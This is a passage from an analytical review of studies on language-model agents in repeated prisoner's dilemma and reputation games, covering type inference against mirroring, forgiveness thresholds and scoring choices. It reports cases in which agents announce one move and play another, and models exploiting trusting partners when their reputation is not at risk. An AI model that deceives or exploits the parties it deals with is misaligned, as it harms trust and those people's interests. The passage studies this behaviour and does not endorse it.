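Grim trigger has the highest regime discrimination, although it learns nothing about its partner after the first defection. The best response scores zero on this measure because a player who knew all four strategies would cooperate with each of them until the last round. Even against strong extortion, steady cooperation earns about 55 points over 30 rounds, compared with about 32 for TFT. An agent can therefore have zero regime discrimination either because it ignores its partner or because it knows exactly how its partner works.

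### Results for five small models

Each of Jung and colleagues' five models played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of the four partners, or 6,000 moves in all.

| Model | Kind | Regime discrimination | Conditional cooperation drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
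| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| gemma-3-12b-it | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |

The reasoning models average +0.29 on regime discrimination and the instruction-tuned models average −0.03. Jung and colleagues conclude that reasoning models adapt to their partners while instruction-tuned models tend towards passive compliance. But individual models vary a lot around these averages. Olmo, for example, differentiated less between partners than Gemma did. With only five models from different developers, the experiment cannot show that reasoning training causes the difference.

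Llama's negative scores rule out mirroring. Llama cooperated more with extortioners than with generous partners, and more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. This is odd, but it earns more against an extortioner than retaliation would.

None of the models scored as high as plain TFT on either measure. Qwen3-8B came close on the conditional cooperation drop, but its regime discrimination was much lower, possibly because it occasionally defected without provocation. A model that defects after 5% of mutually cooperative rounds would maintain unbroken cooperation with a generous partner through a 30-round game only 23% of the time, compared with 75% for a model that defects after 1% of them. Because generous partners usually retaliate, a few such defections can greatly reduce cooperation while hardly changing the conditional cooperation drop.

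These stray defections might come from the single-round calculation described earlier, which Jung and colleagues quote from Qwen3-8B's reasoning. That calculation favours defection against any partner, but looking one round further ahead would have changed the answer for a generous partner. After mutual cooperation, defecting gains 2 points immediately, but it lowers the chance that the strongly generous strategy cooperates in the next round from 100% to 18%. An agent that goes back to cooperating therefore loses about 2.5 points.

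### What the long-horizon reminder changed

Jung and colleagues suspected that reasoning models failed to cooperate because they looked only at the current round. The researchers kept the payoffs and rules the same but added a reminder to the prompt that maximising the payoff in one round may not produce the highest total over the whole game.

In the summary table of their paper, the reminder appears to raise regime discrimination in reasoning models from +0.29 to +0.80. But +0.29 is the average of three models, and +0.80 is the score of Qwen3-8B alone. Their appendix allows a comparison of each model with itself:

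| Model | Measure | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Regime discrimination | +0.53 | +0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | Conditional cooperation drop | +0.93 | +0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Regime discrimination | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Conditional cooperation drop | −0.28 | −0.18 |

Qwen3-8B's gain is therefore 0.27, about half the gain implied by the summary table. Llama barely changed with the reminder. It looks slightly worse in the summary table because the table compares it with an average that includes Gemma.

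The gain is still substantial, given that the reminder is a single sentence with no information about the partner. With the reminder, Qwen3-8B kept cooperating with generous partners for longer. With extortionate partners, its cooperation collapsed quickly with or without it. Jung and colleagues conclude that the model was already capable of reciprocity and had been held back by a short horizon. The result supports this, but a model that became more like tit-for-tat would show the same change, because reciprocity does not require identifying the partner.

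The results against extortion make mirroring more plausible. A model that both looked ahead and understood its partner would have cooperated more with extortioners after the reminder, and its regime discrimination would have fallen towards zero. Failing to do so does not prove mirroring, though, because an extortioner's opening defection looks like ALLD's, and a player who suspected ALLD would have good reason to defect. Adding ALLD to the four partners would show whether a model can distinguish two exploiters that call for opposite responses.

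Jung and colleagues also tried the reminder in groups of five copies of one model, where two of the copies had instructions to keep cooperating. Qwen3-8B again cooperated more and defected later, and the effect on Llama was weaker.

### Measures based on the previous round

Larger studies often describe a model by how it reacts to its partner's previous move. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, against fixed strategies such as TFT, GRIM, ALLC and ALLD and against other models. He calculated how often each model cooperated after the opponent cooperated and after the opponent defected. These rates pool all opponents and all ten cooperation games in the set.

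| Model | Cooperation after cooperation | Cooperation after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Affonso describes Claude Opus 4.6 as close to tit-for-tat, but an agent that identifies each partner could produce the same pattern. Suppose it decides after the first round that ALLD is a defector and defects from then on, but recognises that it should always cooperate with TFT. If it also chooses to cooperate with ALLC, it makes the same moves against all three partners as an agent that mirrors. Neither pooled figures nor separate figures for these games can distinguish the two agents.

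Such measures are better at ruling out explanations. LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected, so it was not mirroring. GPT-5 Nano defected so consistently that any belief it formed about its partner can have had little effect on its moves. *CoopEval* (2026) also conditioned on the co-player's last move and found that models defected against 80 to 100% of co-players who had just defected. This makes unconditional cooperation unlikely but does not explain why the models retaliated.

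The last round gives some further evidence against pure mirroring. Affonso's prompts stated the length of the game, and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases up to round 9 of 10, then never in round 10. A mirroring agent would have kept cooperating with a cooperative partner. The model's final move must have depended on the stated length of the game, but it need not have depended on the partner's type, because defection is the best final move against every type.

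Researchers can also compare a whole sequence of moves with named strategies, as Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) did in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*. However, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) points out that several strategies often fit the same ten rounds.

### The same recent moves after different histories

A better test would hold the recent moves constant and vary the earlier ones. In the following example, the agent's first five moves reveal its partner's rule, and both players defect in rounds 6 and 7 whichever partner the agent faces.

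| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent** | C | D | C | C | D | D | D |
| **TFT** | C | C | D | C | C | D | D |
| **GRIM** | C | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| **ALLD** | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |

An agent that mirrors will defect in round 8 against all three partners. An agent that has inferred their types, and expects enough further rounds, will cooperate with TFT to restore mutual cooperation but defect against GRIM and ALLD. No rule that uses only the last two rounds can produce this difference.

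A model might still pass by counting cooperative moves, because TFT cooperated four times in this history, GRIM twice and ALLD never. Experimenters could check for this by adding a history in which the partner cooperates four times but does not copy the agent's previous moves. They could write all these histories themselves, as Sobotka and colleagues did for partners with fixed odds, so the test would not depend on the model happening to play the right opening.

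The closest experiment to this design, in *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), varied how many previous rounds a model could see, from 0 to 80. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round each time. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw 2 rounds but 20.6% when it saw 80.

A player that only copied the last move would play the same way in both conditions, so this model was doing more than copying. It still may not have been inferring a type. Liu and colleagues suggest that an occasional defection triggers retaliation, and that the record of it stays in a long prompt and makes further defection more likely. A model could respond to the number of defections in its prompt without inferring what kind of player made them.

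The two conditions also differ in their recent moves, because each pair of models created its own history. In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues replaced the visible history with invented records of cooperation and kept the prompt length the same. Cooperation recovered substantially, which shows that the content of the history matters as well as its length. But the replacement presumably changed the latest moves along with the earlier ones, and a mirroring agent would also cooperate after seeing cooperation. Replacing only the earlier records would help show whether the agents use them or just mirror the latest moves.

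In 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation stayed at 95% or higher regardless of the length of the history. Both players were copies of the same model, so steady cooperation could reflect mirroring, unconditional cooperation or a correct belief about the partner.

Other studies remove the history altogether. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares 100 rounds against one opponent with 100 rounds in which the opponent keeps changing and the model sees no history for the current opponent. This tests whether the model responds to its partner. But hiding the history prevents the model from both mirroring its partner and inferring the partner's type, so either could explain a difference between the conditions.

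Kingston and colleagues made a similar comparison with card and board games. Without a record of earlier hands, a model receives the same prompt each time, so a constant choice may be either a considered policy or a default. When they added these records, models repeated a single action less often in 9 of the 13 cases where a decrease could be tested. The models were therefore using the records in most of these cases, but not necessarily to infer an opponent's type.

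### Testing the partner and using the reply

An agent inferring its partner's type should sometimes choose a move to see how the partner responds. When an agent defects as a test, the defection initially looks the same to an experimenter as a random one. The experimenter can look for the difference in the agent's later moves, since a test is useful only if its outcome affects them.

The games of Tirapongprasert and colleagues allow a rough check. In the game against ALLC described earlier, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the other 23. This is consistent with a test, because an agent that defects and meets no retaliation has reason to keep defecting. If it was a test, the same model should return to cooperation when TFT retaliates. But on average, it became more likely to defect against TFT as the game went on.

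These averages do not rule out deliberate tests in some games. A study could compare how often a model returns to cooperation after its first unprovoked defection when the partner retaliates and when it does not. It could also check whether models defect without provocation mainly while the partner's type is still uncertain, since an agent that defects at random would continue to do so after the type was clear.

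### Predicting replies to moves not yet made

Researchers could also ask a model directly how its partner would respond to different moves. After a history of mutual cooperation, the correct predictions for four partners are:

| Partner | Next round, if the agent cooperates now | Next round, if the agent defects now | Two rounds later, if the agent defects now and then cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
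| ALLC | C | C | C |
| TFT | C | D | C |
| GRIM | C | D | D |
| RANDOM | C half the time | C half the time | C half the time |

An agent can mirror its partner, or accurately estimate how often its partner cooperates (as Qwen3-8B did with its estimate of one half), without making any of these predictions. The answers would show whether the model predicts that its own move will affect the partner's next one.

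ALLC, TFT and GRIM are indistinguishable during uninterrupted mutual cooperation. To make the predictions possible, experimenters would have to include in the history an earlier defection and the partner's response to it.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues' multiple-choice question about the opponent's type tests something close to this, since a model that chooses "tit-for-tat" should also make these predictions. But a model could recognise the name from a pattern in the log without working out how such an opponent would reply. Asking for both the name and the predicted replies would show whether they agree. A model that predicts correctly might still play badly, since models in Sobotka and colleagues' experiments often failed to act on information they had.

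### Forgiveness that depends on the type

If a model infers types, its response to a defection should depend on the partner's type. It should usually forgive TFT, which will return to cooperation, but not ALLD. A fixed rule would forgive both at the same rate after the same recent moves.

Affonso's overall figures cannot show this because they combine different opponents. His round-by-round data are public, so other researchers could calculate separate cooperation rates after defections by TFT and by ALLD. They would have to compare rounds with the same recent moves and leave out the last round. For the newest models, this would leave very little evidence, since he ran each combination of model, game and opponent only once.

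Tirapongprasert and colleagues divided the rounds against each partner by whether the model's final belief gave the true type a probability of at least one half. Against TFT, the model tended to cooperate in rounds that met this threshold and to defect in the others.

Type inference should produce this result, but the two groups of rounds probably had different histories. The model was more likely to mistake TFT for ALLD after a run of mutual defection, when mirroring its partner's moves would also lead it to defect. Comparing rounds with the same recent moves but different beliefs would be more informative. The relationship was weak or absent for a GRIM partner that the model had not yet provoked, as expected, since the model had not yet done anything that could identify GRIM.

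Changing the game can also expose a fixed rule. Cooperating with TFT is the best response only if another round is likely enough, so an agent that calculates its best response should defect when the continuation probability is low. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reports a 2023 experiment in which pairs of GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates that hardly changed with the continuation probability or the reward, which suggests that this early model had a fixed stance. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) similarly found in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* that GPT-3.5's decisions in several games depended mainly on the previous round.

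Researchers can also choose a game in which mirroring has no advantage. The three-step task of Sobotka and colleagues is a zero-sum game, so every point the agent gains is a point its partner loses. Copying the partner's last move is not a sensible general rule in such a game, so a correct belief about the partner's type cannot be a by-product of reciprocity. The disadvantage is that players in a zero-sum game cannot forgive each other or cooperate for mutual gain.

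### How to score play against an unconditional cooperator

An agent that recognises ALLC has to decide whether to exploit it or cooperate with it. Over 30 rounds, constant defection earns the agent 150 points and leaves ALLC with 0, while steady cooperation earns each of them 90. Defecting therefore gives the agent 60 more points and its partner 90 fewer.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues count defection as the optimal move. In their illustrative game, the model switched to defection late and earned 136 points, while ALLC earned 21. Steady cooperation would have earned each player 90, so the switch raised the model's score but lowered the combined score from 180 to 157. The researchers plot the combined score as "social utility" but do not use it in their measure of optimal play.

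The experimenter's choice of measure determines which agent looks best. In the next table, the agent's score comes first, and the agent is assumed not to know when the game will end.

| Agent's rule | Against ALLC | Against ALLD | Against TFT | Agent's total | Joint total | Sum of the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 90, 90 | 0, 150 | 90, 90 | 180 | **510** | 150 |
| Always defect | 150, 0 | 30, 30 | 34, 29 | 214 | 273 | 155 |
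| Tit-for-tat | 90, 90 | 29, 34 | 90, 90 | 209 | 423 | **5** |
| Best response to each type | 150, 0 | 30, 30 | 90, 90 | **270** | 390 | 150 |

If the aim is the highest joint payoff, the agent should always cooperate. Cooperating raises the joint score of a round from 5 to 6 against a cooperator and from 2 to 5 against a defector, so the agent never needs to know its partner's type. If the aim is fairness, meaning that the two scores stay close together, TFT is the best rule in the table, and the agent again has no need to infer its partner's type. By this measure of fairness, 30 points each is as good as 90 points each, so it would need to be combined with a measure of how much the players earn.

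Scoring an agent by its own payoff is the only way to reward it for identifying its partner's strategy type. This is a good reason to use that score in a study of inference, particularly where the model is instructed to pursue its own payoff. Tirapongprasert and colleagues tell the model to serve its long-run interest, and Jung and colleagues tell it to maximise its total score. A model that recognises an unconditional cooperator (ALLC) and still cooperates has not followed either instruction.

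Exploitation arguably shouldn't count as success, because the points in a prompt leave out most of what matters in real dealings. In game theory, payoffs are supposed to include any concern a player has for the other, so the player has no further reason to hold back. But few people would say that a company's purchasing agent should take everything it can from a trusting supplier. Affonso, with such commercial agents in mind, calls models that always defect "poor partners in any cooperative venture". A benchmark that rewards exploiting ALLC might also encourage developers to train models to exploit.

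The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Huang and colleagues had ten copies of each model play a public goods game, in which each copy could keep 20 tokens or contribute them to a pot that was doubled and shared equally. They scored models higher for contributing less, because each contributed token returned only 0.2 tokens to its owner. Gemini-1.5-Pro scored a perfect 100 because its copies contributed nothing. Each copy kept 20 tokens per round, but would have received 40 if all had contributed fully. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5's spontaneous cooperation raised the group's welfare but lowered the model's score.

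An older result shows the same ambiguity with ALLC itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments by Fontana and colleagues in which Llama 3 was uncooperative and exploitative unless its opponent always cooperated. The model treated that opponent correctly by a standard of fairness, but not by the standard of its own payoff, since this was the one partner it could have exploited without any risk of retaliation.

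An agent that cooperates with ALLC may have failed to recognise it, or may have recognised it and chosen not to exploit it, and experimenters can't tell which from its moves alone. They could ask the agent to predict ALLC's reply to a defection, then have it play once with an instruction to maximise its own score and once with an instruction to maximise the joint score. An agent that predicts correctly, defects under the first instruction and cooperates under the second understands its partner. If it predicts correctly but cooperates under both, its cooperation reflects a preference or a failure to act on what it knows, rather than a mistake about the partner's type.

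## Reputation against observed play

An agent often knows something about a partner before their first round together, such as a rating or someone else's description. Under Bayes' rule, the agent should use this information to set its starting odds, then update them after each of the partner's moves. Suppose that, because of a bad reputation, an agent thinks its partner is 80% likely to be a constant defector (ALLD) and 20% likely to play tit-for-tat (TFT). With the 6% error rate used earlier, one cooperative move multiplies the odds of TFT by 15.7, so the agent should now think TFT is 80% likely. A second cooperative move should raise that to 98%. When a partner's play contradicts its reputation, the reputation should matter a lot in the first round but very little by the third.

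A partner's bad reputation can also keep the agent from seeing evidence that the reputation is wrong. If the agent defects in the first round as a precaution, a reciprocator defects in the second, and the agent may take this retaliation as proof that the reputation was right.

A good reputation is also ambiguous because both an unconditional cooperator (ALLC) and a reciprocator would earn one, but only the first is safe to exploit. In the reputation part of SODE, Jung and colleagues found that models generally cooperated more with partners who had high public scores. They also saw signs that models exploited highly trustworthy partners when this could not damage their own reputation. *CoopEval* reports that models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history yet. This could be because the models recognised easy targets or because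 they habitually cooperated with newcomers.

An agent has a starting belief about its partner even when nobody describes that partner. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) proposes a way to measure this belief in the trust game, where one player invests money and the other decides how much to return. The method questions the model repeatedly, using each answer as the evidence for the next question. The influence of the initial evidence fades, and the answers settle into a distribution that reflects the model's starting belief.

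### An experiment with misleading reputations

De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested what models do when a partner's reputation conflicts with its moves. Each game lasted 20 rounds and had payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. Each payoff is two points higher than its counterpart in the game used so far, so the incentives are the same. The researchers presented the game as a choice between a "green" and a "blue" investment. They told the models that their partner was a person from an online pool, but a script chose the partner's moves.

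Before the game, the models read either that a questionnaire had shown the partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about the partner. The scripted partner then followed either an extortionate or a generous strategy. After each round, the models saw an uncaptioned picture of the partner's face. A partner with cooperative expressions showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the model, while one with competitive expressions showed the reverse. Both looked angry when the model exploited them. In a third condition, the face stayed neutral.

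The researchers paired each reputation with both strategies equally often, so a good or bad reputation was wrong half the time. The models could not infer this from earlier games because each game started afresh.

The design has 18 combinations of reputation, strategy and expression. Three long-superseded 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each played 39 games per combination (702 games per model). Three models that reason before they answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, each played 10 games per combination (180 games per model).

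The newer models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. Reputation had a smaller effect: cooperation was 61.9% when the partner's reputation was good and 41.5% when it was bad. The partner's expression had no significant overall effect on the models' moves. The older models also responded most to strategy, but expression affected them more than it did the newer models. When de Melo and colleagues pooled their results with those of human players from an earlier study, cooperation was 54.6% with cooperative expressions and 43.6% with competitive ones.

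Written reasoning may not explain the difference between the two generations. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differ in size, training data and safety training. The procedure also differed, because the newer models had to explain every decision. The researchers had left this request out of the older models' main games because it can alter how a model plays.

### Which models overrode the reputation

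Among the older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at setting aside a misleading reputation once it had seen the partner play, and GPT-4o was the worst. All three newer models recovered from a misleading reputation, though GPT-5.2 remained more cautious with generous partners that had bad reputations.

De Melo and colleagues measure each factor's influence with partial eta squared, the variation due to that factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation. For GPT-4o, the value was 0.660 for reputation and 0.717 for strategy, so the description the model read at the start mattered almost as much as how the partner played. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the values were 0.166 and 0.957. This measure can make small differences look large if a model is very consistent. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a higher value for reputation (0.385) than its predecessor, but both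 cooperated with every generous partner in the last round, whatever the partner's reputation.

The last round shows how much a reputation still influences the models after 19 rounds of play. Before each round, the models rated how likely the partner was to cooperate. The table gives the average rating, from 0 to 1, and the share of games in which the player cooperated. It covers only generous partners and averages over the three kinds of expression.

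| Player | Good reputation: expected | Good reputation: cooperated | Bad reputation: expected | Bad reputation: cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.67 | 57% | 0.65 | 47% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.97 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 84% | 0.59 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 98% | 0.45 | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.93 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 | 0.96 | 87% | 0.57 | 30% |
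| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.25 | 0% |

GPT-4o cooperated with almost all generous partners with a good reputation but with fewer than one in five of those with a bad reputation, although both groups followed the same script. GPT-4o's own defections may have produced some of the evidence against the partners with a bad reputation, since a generous partner forgives only some defections and retaliates against the rest.

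De Melo and colleagues also ran six open-weight models, with five games per combination, and found more varied behavior. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 rarely cooperated with a partner that had a bad reputation, even if it played generously. Kimi-VL reliably distinguished between the two strategies but did not respond consistently to reputation. Llama 4 responded only weakly to strategy, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Not all recent models, then, can override a false reputation.

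### Expectations and moves in the last round

Defection is the best last move against every partner, so a player's expectation shouldn't affect it.

GPT-5.2 defected in all 90 of its last rounds with generous partners, even when it predicted that the partner would probably cooperate. This is correct play, though it may look like a belief-action gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in all 90 of its own last rounds with generous partners, and so gave up 2 points each time its partner cooperated. De Melo and colleagues point out that someone who knew which model they were facing could use that knowledge to time a defection.

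Gemini 3's last move varied with what it expected from its partner. It cooperated in 26 of 30 games with generous partners who had good reputations (the paper's text has "always", but its figures give 26) and in 9 of 30 with those who had bad ones. When partners in the bad-reputation group had cooperative expressions, it cooperated in five of ten games, but it never did so when they had competitive expressions. This behaviour is consistent with wanting to return an expected favour, but not with wanting only points.

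Each of these smaller groups has only ten games, so its exact rate is uncertain. A model that cooperates a quarter of the time would still defect in all ten games about 6% of the time. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are much more certain because they were the same in all nine groups.

It may be reasonable for reputation to influence last-round expectations. A partner who plans to cooperate to the end and one who plans to defect in round 20 look the same for 19 rounds. A reputation for competitiveness is one of the few clues that could distinguish them, and the models believed they were playing a person. The same argument would not justify GPT-4o's low cooperation with partners with bad reputations, since its best move was to defect against partners with good ones too.

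The partner's facial expression also had a larger effect on the newer models' expectations (partial eta squared 0.102) than on their moves (0.003). De Melo and colleagues suggest that the models interpret the face correctly but give it little weight when the partner's play is a better guide. A model that copied its partner's last move would produce the same gap, because its expectations would have no effect on its play.

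### Fitting simple rules to the models' moves

De Melo and colleagues summarised each model's play as the *finite automaton* that best fitted its moves. A finite automaton is a small set of states, each with a fixed move, and a rule for changing state after the partner moves. TFT has a cooperating state and a defecting state, and enters whichever matches the partner's last move. Grim trigger (GRIM) has the same two states but never leaves the defecting one. ALLC and ALLD need only one state each.

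The table lists the best fits for the newer models. Where the fit varied with the partner's expression, the table lists the most common fit and the exception.

| Reputation | Partner's strategy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Extortionate | TFT | TFT | TFT |
| Good | Generous | ALLC | ALLC | ALLC |
| Unknown | Extortionate | TFT | TFT | TFT |
| Unknown | Generous | ALLC | ALLC | ALLC (GRIM if competitive face) |
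| Bad | Extortionate | ALLD (a switching rule if competitive face) | ALLD | TFT (ALLD if cooperative face) |
| Bad | Generous | Defect briefly, then cooperate | TFT (defect briefly, then cooperate if cooperative face) | TFT |

When the reputation was good or unknown, the models seem to have used one strategy for extortioners and another for generous partners. De Melo and colleagues call their work a belief-learning analysis, but they fitted the automata to the moves alone and did not estimate how beliefs changed. The mirroring objection therefore applies in full. TFT, like ALLC, cooperates with a generous partner in every round, so a single TFT player could produce all four top rows for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.

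The overall cooperation rates are consistent with this reading. Over 20 rounds, tit-for-tat would cooperate about 11% of the time with Hilbe and colleagues' strong extortioner and 21% with their mild one. If de Melo and colleagues' scripts were similar, the newer models' cooperation rates of 91.2% and 17.7% are close to what tit-for-tat alone would produce. This reading would also mean that the models played poorly against extortion, where steady cooperation earns more.

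Reputation could enter such a rule by setting the first move. A player might defect first because its partner has a bad reputation, and then copy the partner's previous move each round. It would defect for ever against an extortioner that also opens with defection and never cooperates after mutual defection. The player's moves would look like ALLD in the table, although it never identified its partner's strategy type.

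Claude Sonnet 4.6's play with generous partners that had bad reputations is harder to explain by copying. In one example from de Melo and colleagues, Claude defected in round 1 while its partner cooperated. It expected retaliation in round 2 but cooperated anyway, "as an olive branch". A player who only copied would answer that retaliation by defecting in round 3, and the two would take turns defecting until the partner forgave. Against Hilbe and colleagues' strongly generous strategy, this would last about 11 rounds on average. Claude instead quickly returned to cooperating and kept doing so, yet it punished defections by extortioners with good reputations.

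Claude must therefore have used more than the partner's last move, at least in games where the generous partner did retaliate. But it may not have inferred the partner's type, because a fixed rule of accepting retaliation for its own defections and punishing all other defections would produce the same behavior.

A second game gives further evidence against automatic copying. In the *harmony game*, cooperation earns 8 points instead of 7 if the partner cooperates and 7 instead of 3 if it defects, so a player should always cooperate. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, and often gave their partner's defections as a reason to defect. The newer models cooperated in every round of every game. So their reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma depended on the payoffs, whereas the older models sometimes still reciprocated defection when doing so could only lose them points. However,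 this game tests whether a model understands the payoffs, not whether it understands its partner.

The scripts never changed strategy, so the experiment also did not test what a model does when a partner first confirms a good reputation and then begins to exploit it.

### Partners who announce one move and make another

A partner's promises can also be evidence about its type, but only if different types make different promises. Even if they don't, a broken promise is a reason to trust the partner's later promises less. The agent then has to estimate both how its partner plays and how well the partner's announcements predict its moves.

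In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents drawn from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played six different games for 10 rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move and then chose one. It then rated its trust in each of the others on a single scale, from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5 ("reliably follows through"), and saw these ratings when it planned the next round.

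In one of the games, the agents split a restaurant bill. Each earns 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but an agent always earns more by ordering the expensive dish itself. Groups of five Llama agents announced the expensive dish and almost always ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 points each, but their average trust in one another was 1.07. When one GPT-5.2 agent joined four Claude agents, all five kept ordering the expensive dish but soon announced it truthfully. When GPT-5.2 announced first, trust between the two models rose to between 3.6 and 4.1 in the second half of the game. An agent that chose its partners by these trust ratings would prefer an honest defector to a cooperator that misstates its plans.

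In this game, a lone Llama agent earned 0.82 points a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which averaged 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treats announcements as commitments while the other two models treat them as cheap talk. If so, Llama failed to learn from repeated evidence that its partners' promises were false.

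Some of their other figures fit this explanation poorly. In the groups where the lone agent announced first, Llama's moves matched Claude's announcements 55% of the time, while Claude's moves matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents also earned more. In any case, a response to one partner's lies is hard to observe in a group of five, because an agent that retaliates with an expensive order raises the bill for everyone.

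## When agents forgive and when they retaliate

When an agent has only one partner, it can direct its response to a defection at the player that defected. Whether it should retaliate depends on why the partner defected. A reciprocator may defect by mistake, and retaliating then starts a cycle of mutual defection with a partner that meant to cooperate. An exploiter defects because doing so increases its payoff, and it will defect again if the agent forgives it.

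### A slip or an exploiter

Suppose that 80% of partners are reciprocators who slip, defecting by mistake in 5% of rounds, and 20% are exploiters who defect in half of all rounds whatever the agent does. The agent has always cooperated, and its partner defects for the first time after n cooperative rounds. Bayes' rule then gives

P(reciprocator) = (0.8 × 0.95ⁿ × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.95ⁿ × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5ⁿ × 0.5).

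| Cooperative rounds before the defection | Belief in reciprocator before it | Belief in reciprocator after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

A partner that defects in round 1 is probably an exploiter, but one that cooperates for five rounds and defects in round 6 is probably a reciprocator. Each cooperative move adds 0.93 bits of evidence that the partner is a reciprocator and a defection removes 3.3 bits, so one defection cancels between three and four cooperative moves.

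The payoffs determine how sure the agent must be before it forgives. Suppose there is a 90% chance of another round, and the agent either cooperates or defects this round, then cooperates afterwards. If the partner is a reciprocator that plays tit-for-tat (TFT) and makes no more mistakes, cooperating is worth 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 points over the next two rounds and defecting is worth 5, so forgiveness gains 0.7. Against the exploiter, cooperating earns 1.5 points on average and defecting earns 3, so forgiveness loses 1.5. The agent should therefore forgive if it thinks the probability that its partner is the reciprocator is above 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.7), or about 0.68. By this rule, it should retaliate in round 1 and forgive in round 6.

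In shorter games, the agent needs to be more certain that its partner is a reciprocator before forgiving. With a 70% chance of another round, forgiving a reciprocator gains only 0.1 points, and the threshold rises to 0.94. A single retaliation would then be the better choice even in round 6.

Forgiving also gives the agent clearer evidence about its partner. If the agent keeps cooperating after the defection in round 6 and the partner defects again, the agent's belief that the partner is a reciprocator falls from 0.91 to 0.50, and a third defection in a row lowers it to 0.09. If the agent retaliates in round 7 instead, a reciprocator will respond by defecting in round 8. That defection is slight evidence that the partner is a reciprocator, but an agent that overlooks its own retaliation will count it as another unprovoked defection.

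### One rate of forgiveness for everyone

*Generous tit-for-tat* handles mistakes without inferring anything about the partner. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes such rules with two probabilities, p (the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated) and q (the chance after the partner defected). TFT is (1, 0). Generous tit-for-tat keeps p at 1 but raises q above 0, so it forgives a fixed share of defections, whoever makes them.

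If q is too high, defection becomes profitable. Consider a very long game in which a partner of generous tit-for-tat defects once and then returns to cooperation. It gains 5 − 3 = 2 points immediately. In the next round, generous tit-for-tat cooperates with probability q instead of 1, so the partner expects 3q points instead of 3. The defection does not pay as long as

2 ≤ 3(1 − q), which means q ≤ 1/3.

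If q is the rate of forgiveness, a partner that defects in every round earns an average of 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q points per round, which is at most the 3 points from mutual cooperation if q ≤ 1/2. The first limit, 1/3, is tighter, so it is the highest rate of forgiveness that gives partners no reason to defect. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, the limit becomes 1 − 2/(3δ), which is 0.26 when δ = 0.9 and 0.05 when δ = 0.7.

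If two generous players each forgive a defection with probability 1/3, a mistake leads to two retaliatory defections on average before one of them forgives. If they forgive with probability 1/10, it leads to nine. Two players using plain tit-for-tat would keep taking turns defecting until another mistake stopped them.

The single forgiveness rate works less well when partners differ. With the exploiter in the example, generous tit-for-tat cooperates in two thirds of rounds and earns 1 point a round less than constant defection would. It also punishes two thirds of the slips made by a partner with a long record of cooperation. An agent that infers types could forgive nearly all of the cooperative partner's defections and none of the exploiter's.

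### GPT-4 and the partner that defected once

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would forgive a single defection. They submitted the article in December 2023, and its models, including GPT-4, are long superseded. The prompt told the model that each game would last ten rounds. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 10 and the other got 0. One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine.

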